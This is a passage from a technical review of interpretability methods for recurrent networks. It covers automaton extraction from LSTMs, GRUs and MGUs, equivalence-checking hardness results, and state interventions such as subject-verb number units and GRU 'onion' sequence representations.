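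They repeated the analysis after each of 50 passes through the training data. At first the network always predicted that nothing had flipped. By about the 27th pass it could correct every single fault. The link between the right pairs diverged from the link between irrelevant pairs at about the time performance began to improve, so attribution could help monitor training when a direct test is impractical.

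The method also revealed a likely fault in another network. Information in a quantum computer can suffer bit flips and phase flips. Two separate LSTMs, one for each kind of error, remained useful up to physical error rates roughly twice as high as a single LSTM with two outputs, though Bödeker and colleagues had hoped the combined network would predict both better. The method assigned importance for the combined network's bit-flip output to pairs of measurements that indicate only phase flips.

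This diagnosis is plausible and more specific than the drop in performance alone could provide, but it rests on correlations between importance scores. Bödeker and colleagues did not test whether the bit-flip output made fewer errors when prevented from using the irrelevant pairs. They also scored only the inputs, not the units in the inner layers, so the study doesn't show which cells store a flag or which gates preserve it.

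### When gates depend only on the current input

Tracing a prediction is hard largely because the gates depend on earlier words through the hidden state. The minGRU and minLSTM remove that dependence, so each write and each forget gate in the first layer is a function of one word, which makes that layer much easier to trace.

If we remove the second word from the three-word example, a minLSTM's state would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.50 instead of 0.36, because the other words' gates and writes do not depend on it. The second word therefore lowered the state by exactly 0.14. Of that, 0.10 came from what remained of its negative write, and 0.04 came from its forget gate reducing the first word's contribution. In an ordinary LSTM, finding the effect of removing a word requires running the network again.

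Even here, the 0.04 depends on both words, because it is the product of a value written at the first word and a gate set at the second. An attribution method still needs a rule for dividing it between them. The unrolled sum subtracts it from the first word's share, while removing the second word and measuring the change attributes it to the second word.

The advantage also shrinks with depth, because the gates in a second layer take the first layer's state as input and so depend on earlier words again. A single-layer model is the easiest to trace, but Feng and colleagues needed more than one layer to solve selective copying.

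## Replacing the network with a finite state automaton

Attribution explains one prediction at a time, whereas a finite state automaton with the same outputs as the network would explain all of them, because a person could trace any input through it. The automaton below determines whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains three zeros in a row.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
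|---|---|---|
| A: no zeros just before (start) | B | A |
| B: one zero just before | C | A |
| C: two zeros just before | D | A |
| D: found 000 | D | D |

The automaton starts in state A, and the sequence 10001 takes it to A, B, C, D and D, so the answer is yes. Four is the smallest number of states that works for sequences of any length.

A recurrent network also moves from state to state as it reads, but it may never reach exactly the same vector twice. To extract an automaton, a researcher has to decide which vectors to treat as the same state.

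### From grids to clusters

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes an early method that Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles published in 1996. The method divides each unit's range into equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. It starts in the box that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol and records which box the network lands in, then repeats this from every new box. Each box becomes one state of the automaton.

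The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. If each unit's range is split into two intervals, the 8-unit networks that Omlin and Giles used have 256 boxes, and a 50-unit network has about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks with 50 or more units, it did not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost none of the test sequences of 1,000 symbols.

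Clustering avoids this problem by grouping only the states that the network visits. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the recorded vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher has to choose k in advance.

### Hou and Zhou's method

In 2018, Hou and Zhou used clustering to extract automata from LSTMs, GRUs, MGUs and ungated networks.

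1. **Record the states.** Run the trained network on a set of sequences and save its hidden state after every item.
2. **Cluster them.** Divide the saved vectors into k clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and a separate start state is added.
3. **Label the states.** Apply the network's own classifier to the centre of each cluster. If the result is positive, sequences that end in that state count as positive.
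4. **Choose the transitions.** For each state and symbol, count where the network went next and keep only the most frequent destination.

Suppose the network read a 0 in cluster 3 80 times, moving to cluster 5 in 50 cases and to cluster 2 in the other 30. The automaton always moves to cluster 5 when it reads a 0 in cluster 3, so it differs from the network in 30 of the 80 cases. Hou and Zhou accept these mismatches because they leave a single path for a person to follow.

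A second version adds each item's position to its vector before clustering, so that neighbouring steps of a sequence tend to fall in the same cluster. In one test, positions went up to 20, whereas every component of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1. Unless the positions were rescaled, they would have influenced the clusters more than the hidden states did.

### Comparing the four networks

Hou and Zhou gave every network three layers of 10 units and trained each type five times. The first task was to pick out 0110 from the 16 possible sequences of four symbols, and the second was to spot 000 in sequences of 5 to 20 symbols. The table shows how many clusters the plain version of the method needed before the automaton first reached 100% accuracy on 0110 and 70% on 000.

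| Network | Gates | 0110, five trials | Average | 000, five trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 0 | 13, 9, 6, 5, 22 | 11 | 84, 28, 28, 41, 180 | 72.2 |
| MGU | 1 | 5, 8, 6, 5, 6 | 6 | 38, 6, 9, 8, 7 | 13.6 |
| GRU | 2 | 7, 25, 8, 8, 9 | 11.2 | over 200, 109, over 200, 85, over 200 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 3 | 13, 9, 12, 17, 22 | 14.6 | 26, 72, 20, 19, 22 | 31.8 |

(The GRU's five results on 0110 actually average 11.4. Its average on 000 is too low, because Hou and Zhou counted each failure at 200 clusters as 201.)

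They conclude that a recurrent network needs gates, "but the less the better". The MGU needed the fewest clusters on average in both tasks, and its small automata are a point in its favour because it had roughly matched the GRU's accuracy in the 2016 tests. But the results don't show that each extra gate makes a network harder to describe. On 000, the three-gate LSTM needed far fewer clusters than the two-gate GRU. On 0110, the GRU's average depends heavily on one trial that needed 25 clusters, and its median was 8, against 6 for the MGU.

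Five trials are also very few when the results for one type of network range from 28 to 180. Zhi-Hua Zhou helped design the MGU, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

The method may also put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because Hou and Zhou describe clustering the hidden state h but not the LSTM's cell state c. Two time steps with the same h but different values of c would fall into the same cluster, even though the network might respond differently to the next symbol.

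Other studies suggest that the number of gates is not the main factor. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) extracted automata from five types of network trained on the Tomita languages, a benchmark of seven simple sets of binary strings. Second-order networks, which have no gates and compute each new state from products of input and state components, gave the best and most stable results. For the other four types, including the LSTM and the GRU, the quality of the automata varied greatly between languages, so a ranking based on two tasks could easily change with a third. The study did not include the MGU.

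### What the cluster counts measure

Four states are enough to detect 000, so the counts of 72 and 159 aren't the number of states the task requires. They aren't the size of a perfect solution either, because the automata only had to reach 70%. A three-state automaton that mistakenly looked for two zeros in a row would score about 70% if the sequences were uniformly random and all lengths were equally common.

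On 0110, the MGU's counts are close to the expected number. The smallest automaton that accepts only 0110 has six states. Hou and Zhou add a separate start state, so five clusters are enough, and the MGU needed only five in two trials.

One reason for a higher count is that a network can use several clusters for one state of the smallest automaton. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) set the weights of ungated networks by hand to imitate known automata. Such a network forms a cluster for every transition, so the four-state automaton above would give eight clusters. A standard procedure can merge states that always lead to the same answers, but Hou and Zhou's method does not include it.

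*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) also reports that it became easier to extract an automaton from a network when training continued after the network had learned the language perfectly. The paper suggests that further training draws the vectors for the same automaton state closer together. If so, a large number of clusters may partly result from ending training early. This may apply to Hou and Zhou's networks, none of which had fully mastered the 000 task.

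The assumption that hidden states form meaningful clusters has held up better than the ranking of gates. Muškardin and colleagues tested it on 1,350 ungated, LSTM and GRU networks trained on languages with known automata. They ran each network alongside the correct automaton and labelled every hidden state (h and c together for LSTMs) with the automaton's state at that step. In well-trained networks, simple classifiers could separate the hidden states by label, and clustering without the labels usually grouped together those with the same label.

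### Two states for film reviews

Hou and Zhou also trained their networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tried 2 to 20 clusters and found that fewer worked better, so they report only automata with two clusters.

Accuracy measures how often an automaton gives the right answer. Fidelity measures how often it gives the same answer as the network, including the network's mistakes, so it is more relevant for judging whether the automaton describes the network. Where the table has two figures, the first is for plain clustering and the second for clustering with positions.

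| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 64.7% | 60.4%, 59.2% | 72.9%, 71.9% |
| MGU | 81.8% | 70.1%, 74.0% | 74.9%, 77.8% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 66.2%, 69.9% | 72.1%, 74.6% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9%, 66.9% | 75.1%, 75.3% |

The MGU's automata were the most accurate, but the MGU was also the most accurate network. Fidelity was similar across the four types, and with plain clustering it was slightly higher for the LSTM than for the MGU. The reviews therefore give little support to the idea that a network with fewer gates is easier to replace with an automaton.

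Hou and Zhou suggest that such automata could replace networks where lives are at risk. An automaton that disagrees with its network on about one review in four is not nearly good enough for that. Its score may also be too high, because they extracted the automata from the same 200 reviews they used for testing. They did this so that every word in the test would have a transition.

With positions included in the clustering, a vote among the five MGU automata reached 85.0%, which is better than the MGU itself. The group is a useful classifier, but it can't be a faithful description of the network, because some of its answers must differ from the network's.

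A two-state automaton is easy to read because each word can only leave the state alone, set it to positive, set it to negative or reverse it. The final classification depends on the last word that set the state and on any reversals after it, so the automaton cannot weigh ten compliments against one complaint.

Most of the words that changed the state had a sentiment that matched the direction of the change. In two of the MGU automata, the words that moved the state to positive included "wonderful", "excellent" and "fascinating", but also 17 that Hou and Zhou classed as negative, such as "painful". In two others, the words that moved the state to negative included "dullest", "boring" and "worst", and only six of those listed were positive.

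This is reasonable evidence that the MGU responds to words that express sentiment, but the words were sorted leniently. The positive list includes "ordered", "blues" and the name "Hongsheng". Many words probably occurred only once or twice in 200 reviews, so a transition may reflect the surrounding sentence more than the word.

### Building the automaton from the network's answers

Weiss and colleagues build the automaton from the network's outputs, so they do not have to choose a number of clusters. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

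1. **Test strings.** Run the network on many short strings. If two beginnings lead to different answers when the same ending follows, they must belong to different states. In the 000 task, "1" and "10" are different because adding "00" gives 100 in one case and 1000 in the other.
2. **Propose an automaton.** Build the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far.
3. **Look for a disagreement.** Divide the network's hidden states into rough regions, treat these as a second automaton and compare the two. Where they differ, run the string through the network to find out which is wrong.
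4. **Correct the mistake.** If the proposed automaton was wrong, add the string to the evidence and return to step 1. If the regions were too coarse, split one and continue the search.

The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every state in the result is there because of answers the network gave, so a poor division of the hidden states cannot add unnecessary ones. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network on every string.

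One of the Tomita languages consists of all strings that do not contain 000, so recognising it is the same task as Hou and Zhou's. Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for it in under two seconds from a GRU with two layers of 100 units. The two results aren't directly comparable because this GRU was larger and better trained than Hou and Zhou's, but their result shows that a small automaton can describe what a GRU has learned despite its second gate.

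They also trained GRUs on random languages whose smallest automata have ten states. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols.

Balanced brackets are harder, because no finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting. An LSTM can in principle go further by counting, as Merrill proved for saturated gates. Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of automata from a GRU and an LSTM, each correct to one level deeper than the last. They reached a depth of eight before the extraction ran out of time. Clustering, with up to 100 clusters, only produced automata that roughly handled three levels and accepted some unbalanced strings.

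The search for disagreements also uncovered mistakes in networks that had seemed perfect. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon showed that this network accepted "25.net", which isn't an email address. After 400 seconds the method still hadn't produced a useful automaton for the network, and one with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings.

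That failure reflects a general weakness of L*, which treats every error a network makes as part of the language. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) compared L* with clustering on 3,600 networks. The two methods did about equally well on Tomita languages that the networks had learned perfectly. When training stopped early, L* produced automata with more than 100 states for two of the languages, while clustering produced close to the correct number.

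Many of the automata that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs scored below 50% on nested brackets of several types. The GRU was the best network on these languages, but the best automata came from a second-order network. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily researchers can extract an automaton from it.

L* also shows less than clustering does about how a network stores information. It uses the hidden states only to find disagreements, so the final automaton describes what the network does but not which units or gates keep track of the automaton's states.

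### Weighted automata

Ordinary automata are a poor fit for text classifiers, which output probabilities and read thousands of different words. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the observed transitions and gives each a weight. If a word moved the network from state 1 to state 2 three times and left it in state 1 once, Hou and Zhou's method would keep only the transition to state 2, while a weighted automaton would keep both, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The automaton then multiplies the weights along the sentence to score each class.

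They tested this on two LSTMs, one that sorted news titles into seven topics and one that detected toxic comments. Most combinations of a word and a state never occurred. They estimated that half of the 20,317 words in the news data appeared about twice or less. The automaton therefore needed a rule for the missing transitions, and the table shows how fidelity depended on that rule, with 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments.

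| Rule for missing transitions | News titles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Give them no weight | 26% | 57% |
| Treat all next states as equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar states, or stay put | 80% | 91% |
| Same, with extra weight on staying put and more example sentences | 84% | 94% |

With the first two rules, fidelity fell as the number of clusters rose, because the same data had to cover more combinations. This may also be why two clusters worked best for Hou and Zhou's reviews.

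Agreement of 84% and 94% is high enough to be useful, but part of it comes from rules that Wei and colleagues designed rather than observed in the LSTM. Their automaton also describes the LSTM's memory only indirectly, because they clustered the probabilities it predicted after each word, not its hidden states. For example, a classifier might give the same neutral prediction after "it used to be my" and "it has always been my". Clustering by prediction would then merge the two states, even though the classifier's memory has to differ between them for "favorite" to have opposite effects.

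Wei and colleagues tested the automaton's predictions on the LSTM itself. The automaton's weights indicated that the LSTM treated "exercise" and "sports" very differently, although the words are close in meaning. The LSTM classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health news with 98.9% probability. When they replaced "exercise" with "sports", it classified the title as sport with 92.7% probability. Across the news titles, replacing one influential word with a synonym chosen using the automaton made the LSTM misclassify the title 34% of the time, compared with 17% for synonyms chosen without it. This is better evidence than a list of plausible words, because the automaton correctly predicted weaknesses in the LSTM.

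### Extraction since 2025

Recent work has extended extraction to more realistic data, though often with networks that are easier to extract from. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, extracted transducers, which are automata that produce output as they read. One task was to produce the right form of a word from its dictionary form and a grammatical description, such as "runs" from "run". They clustered the hidden states and then split any cluster in which the same symbol led to conflicting results.

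For Cebuano, the extracted transducer scored 86.5%, the same as one written by hand, but it had 280 states compared with 30. A faithful automaton can still be too large for a person to understand, and its size is not evidence of how many states the task needs.

Ginn and colleagues chose ungated networks, partly because earlier studies had found it harder to extract automata from gated ones. They also argue that LSTMs and GRUs break the rule that the next state depends only on the current one. That is true of an LSTM's hidden state h alone, but not of h and the cell state c together, or of a GRU's hidden state. They also added a training penalty to make their networks behave more like automata, so their results are weak evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

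An ordinary automaton needs a transition for every possible symbol, so it cannot handle inputs such as temperature readings, which can take infinitely many values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses lattice automata, which can handle such inputs.

Researchers can also use extraction to follow how a network learns. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the parity task and starts by treating the hidden state after each sequence as a separate state. If two sequences lead to the same vector, the network must respond identically to anything that follows, so they share a state. A network that merges enough sequences this way can handle longer ones with a fixed number of states.

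### Why checking an automaton is hard

A general test of whether an automaton closely matches a network on every input would be useful, but such a test is hard for models that assign a probability to every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount for at least one string up to a given length. An efficient general method for this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

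The proof starts from one of those problems, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

1. Write each possible assignment of true and false to n variables as a string of n ones and zeros.
2. Build a probabilistic automaton that gives a string a higher probability the more conditions it satisfies.
3. Build a network that ignores its input and gives all strings of the same length the same probability.
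4. The largest difference between the two then shows whether any string satisfies every condition.

The network in this proof has no memory and needs only two bits per number, so Marzouk and de la Higuera say the result extends easily to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision. An MGU can also ignore its input, so removing gates would not make the general problem easier.

They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a network with unlimited precision and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, matches a given automaton exactly on strings of every length. They left open whether the same holds for sigmoid and tanh, the functions in gated units.

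These results apply to methods that must work for every network and automaton, so particular cases can still be easy. If the probabilities in each model add up to 1, there is a procedure that always finishes. To look for a difference greater than 0.01, it lists strings until they account for at least 99% of the probability in both models. No remaining string can have a probability above 0.01 in either model, so none can differ by more than that. The list may be far too long to be practical.

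A single counterexample proves that an automaton and a network differ, and Weiss and colleagues often found one within seconds. If the two agree on 2,000 randomly chosen strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.15% of strings chosen the same way. But random tests can easily miss unusual strings. The email LSTM had passed a test of 2,000 strings before Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted "25.net".

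## Changing the states to test what they do

Weiss and colleagues exposed the email network's mistake by choosing its input. A researcher can instead change the network's memory to test whether the network uses something stored there. In this kind of test, called an intervention, the researcher pauses the network partway through a sequence, alters its state, lets it continue and compares its output with what it would have been without the change. The trained weights stay as they are, unlike in the earlier ablation studies.

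A probe might find that one unit is high whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. Other units may be high too, and the output could depend on any of them. If a researcher lowers only that unit and the network switches from "greet" to "greets", the unit must have affected the verb. If changing a value has no effect, the network may not be using it, even if a probe can decode it well. For example, changing the value stored in an LSTM cell has no effect if the network clears the cell before its output gate opens.

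### Nudging an LSTM towards the right verb

Two early studies used subject-verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. A language model passes if it gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Both studies examined the same network, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, not specifically for agreement.

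*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) started with probes that predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. When the network chose the right verb, probes on the second layer were 90% accurate for the hidden state, 91% for the cell state and 86% to 87% for the three gates. They were only 60% to 65% accurate when it chose the wrong one.

A probe trained on cell states at the subject worked poorly a few words later, but probes trained at different words between the subject and the verb worked fairly well on each other's states. The LSTM therefore seems to store the subject's grammatical number in one form at the subject and in another afterwards. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so Giulianelli and colleagues changed the states there.

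1. Run the network up to the subject and pause it.
2. Apply a probe to the hidden state and the cell state of each layer.
3. Shift each state slightly in the direction that brings its probe's prediction closer to the correct number.
4. Let the network read the rest of the sentence without further changes.

For a logistic probe, the shift has a simple form. Let w be the probe's weights, p the probability it gives to "plural", and y the correct answer (1 for plural, 0 for singular). With the step size of 0.5 that Giulianelli and colleagues used, the new state is

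```
h′ = h + 0.5 (y − p) w
```

When the subject is plural, the state moves by 0.35w if the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.3, but by only 0.01w if that probability is already 0.98.

The nudge raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences, a gain of three sentences. On 369 nonsense versions, which replace the words with random ones of the same grammatical kind, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18. The second increase is smaller in percentage points but is better evidence because it comes from more sentences.

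One example began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the nudge, the network scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The nudge barely changed the score of "suggests" but made "suggest" much less likely. Predictions for the other words hardly changed. At later words, probes could also read the correct grammatical number more accurately from the gates, even though the gates had not been edited directly.

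Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their probes found features the LSTM uses. This is reasonable, because moving the state in a direction the network didn't use would not have changed its verbs. A useful further test would have been to nudge states towards the wrong grammatical number, which should have lowered accuracy. Their method can't improve a language model in practice, because it requires the right answer before the verb arrives. It also shifts hundreds of units at once, so it doesn't show which of them encode grammatical number.

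### Two units that carry number over a distance

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for those units by setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. They tested agreement on sets of 600 artificial sentences with the same structure. Units 776 and 988 stood out. In the table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

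| Type of sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

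Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without unit 776, the network could no longer keep track of a plural subject when a singular noun came between it and the verb. Removing unit 988 caused the same problem for singular subjects when the noun in between was plural. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

Their gates show how they hold the number. In "the boy near the cars greets", the singular unit works as follows:

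1. **At "boy"**, the forget gate closes and clears the old contents. The input gate opens, and the cell stores a negative value.
2. **Between "boy" and the verb**, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the cell keeps its value and "cars" cannot overwrite it.
3. **Just before the verb**, the output gate opens. The unit's weights to the output layer turn the negative value into higher probabilities for singular verbs.

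If the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays closed, and the plural unit stores a value instead. This probably explains why setting either unit to zero affects only one kind of subject. After a plural subject, for example, the singular unit should already hold almost nothing, so setting it to zero changes little.

The real gates match this description except that the input gate doesn't close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns such as "car doors", where the second noun determines the number.

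Lakretz and colleagues found a likely source of these gates' timing in unit 1150. Its cell value rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause with its own verb comes in between. The unit has unusually strong weights to the gates of both number units, positive for the forget gates and negative for the input gates. A positive value in unit 1150 therefore pushes the number units to keep their contents and block new ones, and a negative value does the reverse.

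The evidence for this controlling role is weaker than the evidence for the number units, because it rests mainly on weights and recorded values. Lakretz and colleagues removed 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, but only removing unit 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hard sentences. Other units probably help keep the gate values steady. Removing a group of units related to sentence structure did reduce accuracy on most of the sentence types with a misleading noun, by more than removing random groups of the same size.

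Besides the two long-range number units, Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range units that store the number of the most recent noun. The network still handled easy sentences without the two long-range units, but removing the ten short-range units lowered its accuracy on those sentences. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always held the right number, so the short-range units may have caused the mistake.

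This might also explain one of the probe results from *Under the Hood*. In sentences that the network got wrong, the accuracy of probes on the whole cell state fell below chance after the misleading noun. A probe that combined both kinds of unit could have followed the short-range ones, even while the long-range ones still held the correct number. The two studies used different sentences, so this is only a guess.

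Lakretz and colleagues measured each unit's effect over thousands of sentences, unlike the intervention on the sentiment neuron. They also reproduced their main findings in networks trained from different random starts. The number units are therefore among the best-supported examples of readable memory in an LSTM.

### Swapping parts of a GRU's memory

Each number unit stores one fact with two possible values. A memory that has to hold a whole sequence at once is a harder case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. During the repetition, each token the network produced became its next input. The researchers chose the GRU because it has only one state to edit, while the LSTM has two.

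Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units, five of each size, to repeat sequences of tokens, using a million sequences. The networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated essentially all of them. When a network finishes reading a sequence, its hidden state must contain every token and its position, so the researchers edited that state.

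Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of hidden states that stores that position's token and nothing else. A direction can be a single unit or a fixed mixture of several. If the hypothesis is right, copying one position's subspace from another run should replace that token and leave the others alone. For example:

| Run | Sequence |
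|---|---|
| State to be edited | T R B P |
| State to copy from | K F M S |
| Expected output after copying positions 1 and 3 | K R M P |

To find the subspaces, Csordás and colleagues adapted a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method learns a rotation, which describes the same state using new axes, each a mixture of the original units. They also learned which axes belong to which position. They trained the rotation and the assignment of axes so that the swaps produced the expected sequences, and left the GRU's weights unchanged.

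Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit this task because a network that has just produced R could look for the stored pair that begins with R and produce its second member. When a token occurs twice, the network would need something more than the pairs. The table shows how often each type of edit, including a third type described below, produced exactly the expected sequence.

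| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale token vectors by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Linear subspaces explain the largest networks very well but fail completely for the smallest, even though those networks could still do the task. Csordás and colleagues looked for an explanation in the update gates.

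In the 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply, and different units' gates closed at different positions. A GRU unit takes a new value while its update gate is open and keeps that value once the gate closes, so a unit whose gate stays open through the third token and then closes keeps what it wrote at that token. Because groups of units close their gates at different times, each position has its own part of the state.

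In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each new token entered the state with a smaller weight than the one before, and no group of units belonged to one position. Suppose a gate is 0.9 at the first token, 0.3 at the second and 0.12 at the third. Each token's final weight is its own gate value multiplied by one minus each later gate value, which gives 0.55, 0.26 and 0.12. A constant gate of 0.3 would reverse the order, giving 0.15, 0.21 and 0.30. The decreasing weights suggested that the small networks mark a token's position by the magnitude of its contribution to the state.

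### Storing two tokens at different magnitudes

For example, suppose a memory holds only two numbers. Token A is the vector (1, 0) and token B is the vector (0, 1). The memory stores the first token's vector unchanged, then adds 0.4 times the second token's vector.

| Sequence | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| B B | (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| B A | (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) | (0.4, 1) |
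| A B | (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) | (1, 0.4) |
| A A | (1, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) |

To repeat the sequence A B, the network starts with (1, 0.4). The first number is larger, so the network produces A. It then receives A as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.4), so it produces B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

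The four memories lie on a straight line, and their first numbers are 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4. A cut-off of 0.7 separates the sequences that start with B from those that start with A. But the second token alternates along the line (B, A, B, A), so no single cut-off can separate its two values. A linear probe therefore cannot read the second token, even though the memory stores it exactly.

Editing is still easy if the scale is known. Adding 0.4 × (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), to the memory for A B changes the second token to A and gives (1.4, 0), the correct state for A A. Adding the full difference B − A, or (−1, 1), to the original memory changes the first token to B and gives (0, 1.4), the state for B B. Both edits move the memory along the same line, so no direction is specific to one position.

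The factor of 0.4 comes from a simplified model that Csordás and colleagues built to demonstrate the idea. With a factor below 0.5, all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. The ninth token's size would be only 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, so numerical precision eventually limits the length of the sequence.

For the real GRUs, they learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position j:

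```
h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old)        where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b
```

The four values g, γ, β and b differ between units but are the same for every token, and the γʲ term makes the scale shrink with position. This edit produced the right sequence in 83% of cases at 48 units and 87% at 64. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the shrinking, accuracy at 64 units fell to 21%.

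A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the final state of a 64-unit network in only 1% of cases, and a probe with a hidden layer did so in 4%. A probe that read the largest token, subtracted it and repeated the process did so in 97%. A researcher who had tried only the first two probes might have concluded that the state no longer held the sequence.

Storing tokens by magnitude suits the small networks because it takes only 30 directions, one for each symbol. A separate direction for each symbol at each of nine positions would take 270, which is a lot to fit into 64 units.

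In the third row of the table, the magnitude edit worked in 94% of cases at 1,024 units, even though that network has a separate subspace for every position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate sharply closing gates by giving different units different scales. A successful edit therefore shows that a description is good enough to control the output, but a different description of the same state may work as well or better.

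### The linear representation hypothesis

The onion result matters beyond GRUs because much research on neural networks is based on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that became popular in 2022, this is the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal states. In the best-known example, adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the word vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

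In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include the onion GRUs and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it doesn't require every feature to be linear.

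Lee and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis for one feature at a time, specifying the model, location and dataset. They also separate the claim that a linear probe can decode the feature from the claim that changing the feature changes the output as expected, which researchers often confuse.

The GRU study shows why those details matter. The survey lists the study's model simply as "GRU" and its representation as non-linear. But a 1,024-unit GRU trained on the same task stored the tokens linearly by both tests. Feedback also mattered, because an onion representation needs the network's own outputs as input to remove each layer. When Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-unit GRUs without that feedback, swapping subspaces for pairs worked in 95% of cases and the magnitude edit in only 41%.

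Csordás and colleagues accept that onion representations may be useful only for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, and they don't know whether networks trained on more realistic tasks use them. The counterexample is convincing for small GRUs on the repeat task, but it provides little evidence of how common these representations are elsewhere.

### Giving one input another input's cell

Swapping can also test an LSTM's cell state without assuming anything about directions. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) adds an LSTM cell to a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. The cell state passes from one repeat to the next, so the forget gate controls how much the cell keeps between repeats instead of between words. The transformer's main state, called the stream, is also passed on.

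The task used Rule 30, which turns one row of 64 zeros and ones into the next. The network had to compute up to 12 or 20 rows and then return one of the earlier ones. Three networks of each kind learned this, getting an average of 86.3% and 67.6% of requested rows completely correct. Setting the cell to zero just before the answer reduced these scores to 58.6% and 38.7%. The networks could still return the current row, which requires no memory, so the cell matters for recalling earlier ones.

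To test whether the cell contains the rows themselves, Kavuncu and Hafez ran the network on two unrelated inputs and replaced the first input's cell with the second's. The network should then return the second input's row if the requested row is in the cell, or the first input's row as usual if it is in the stream.

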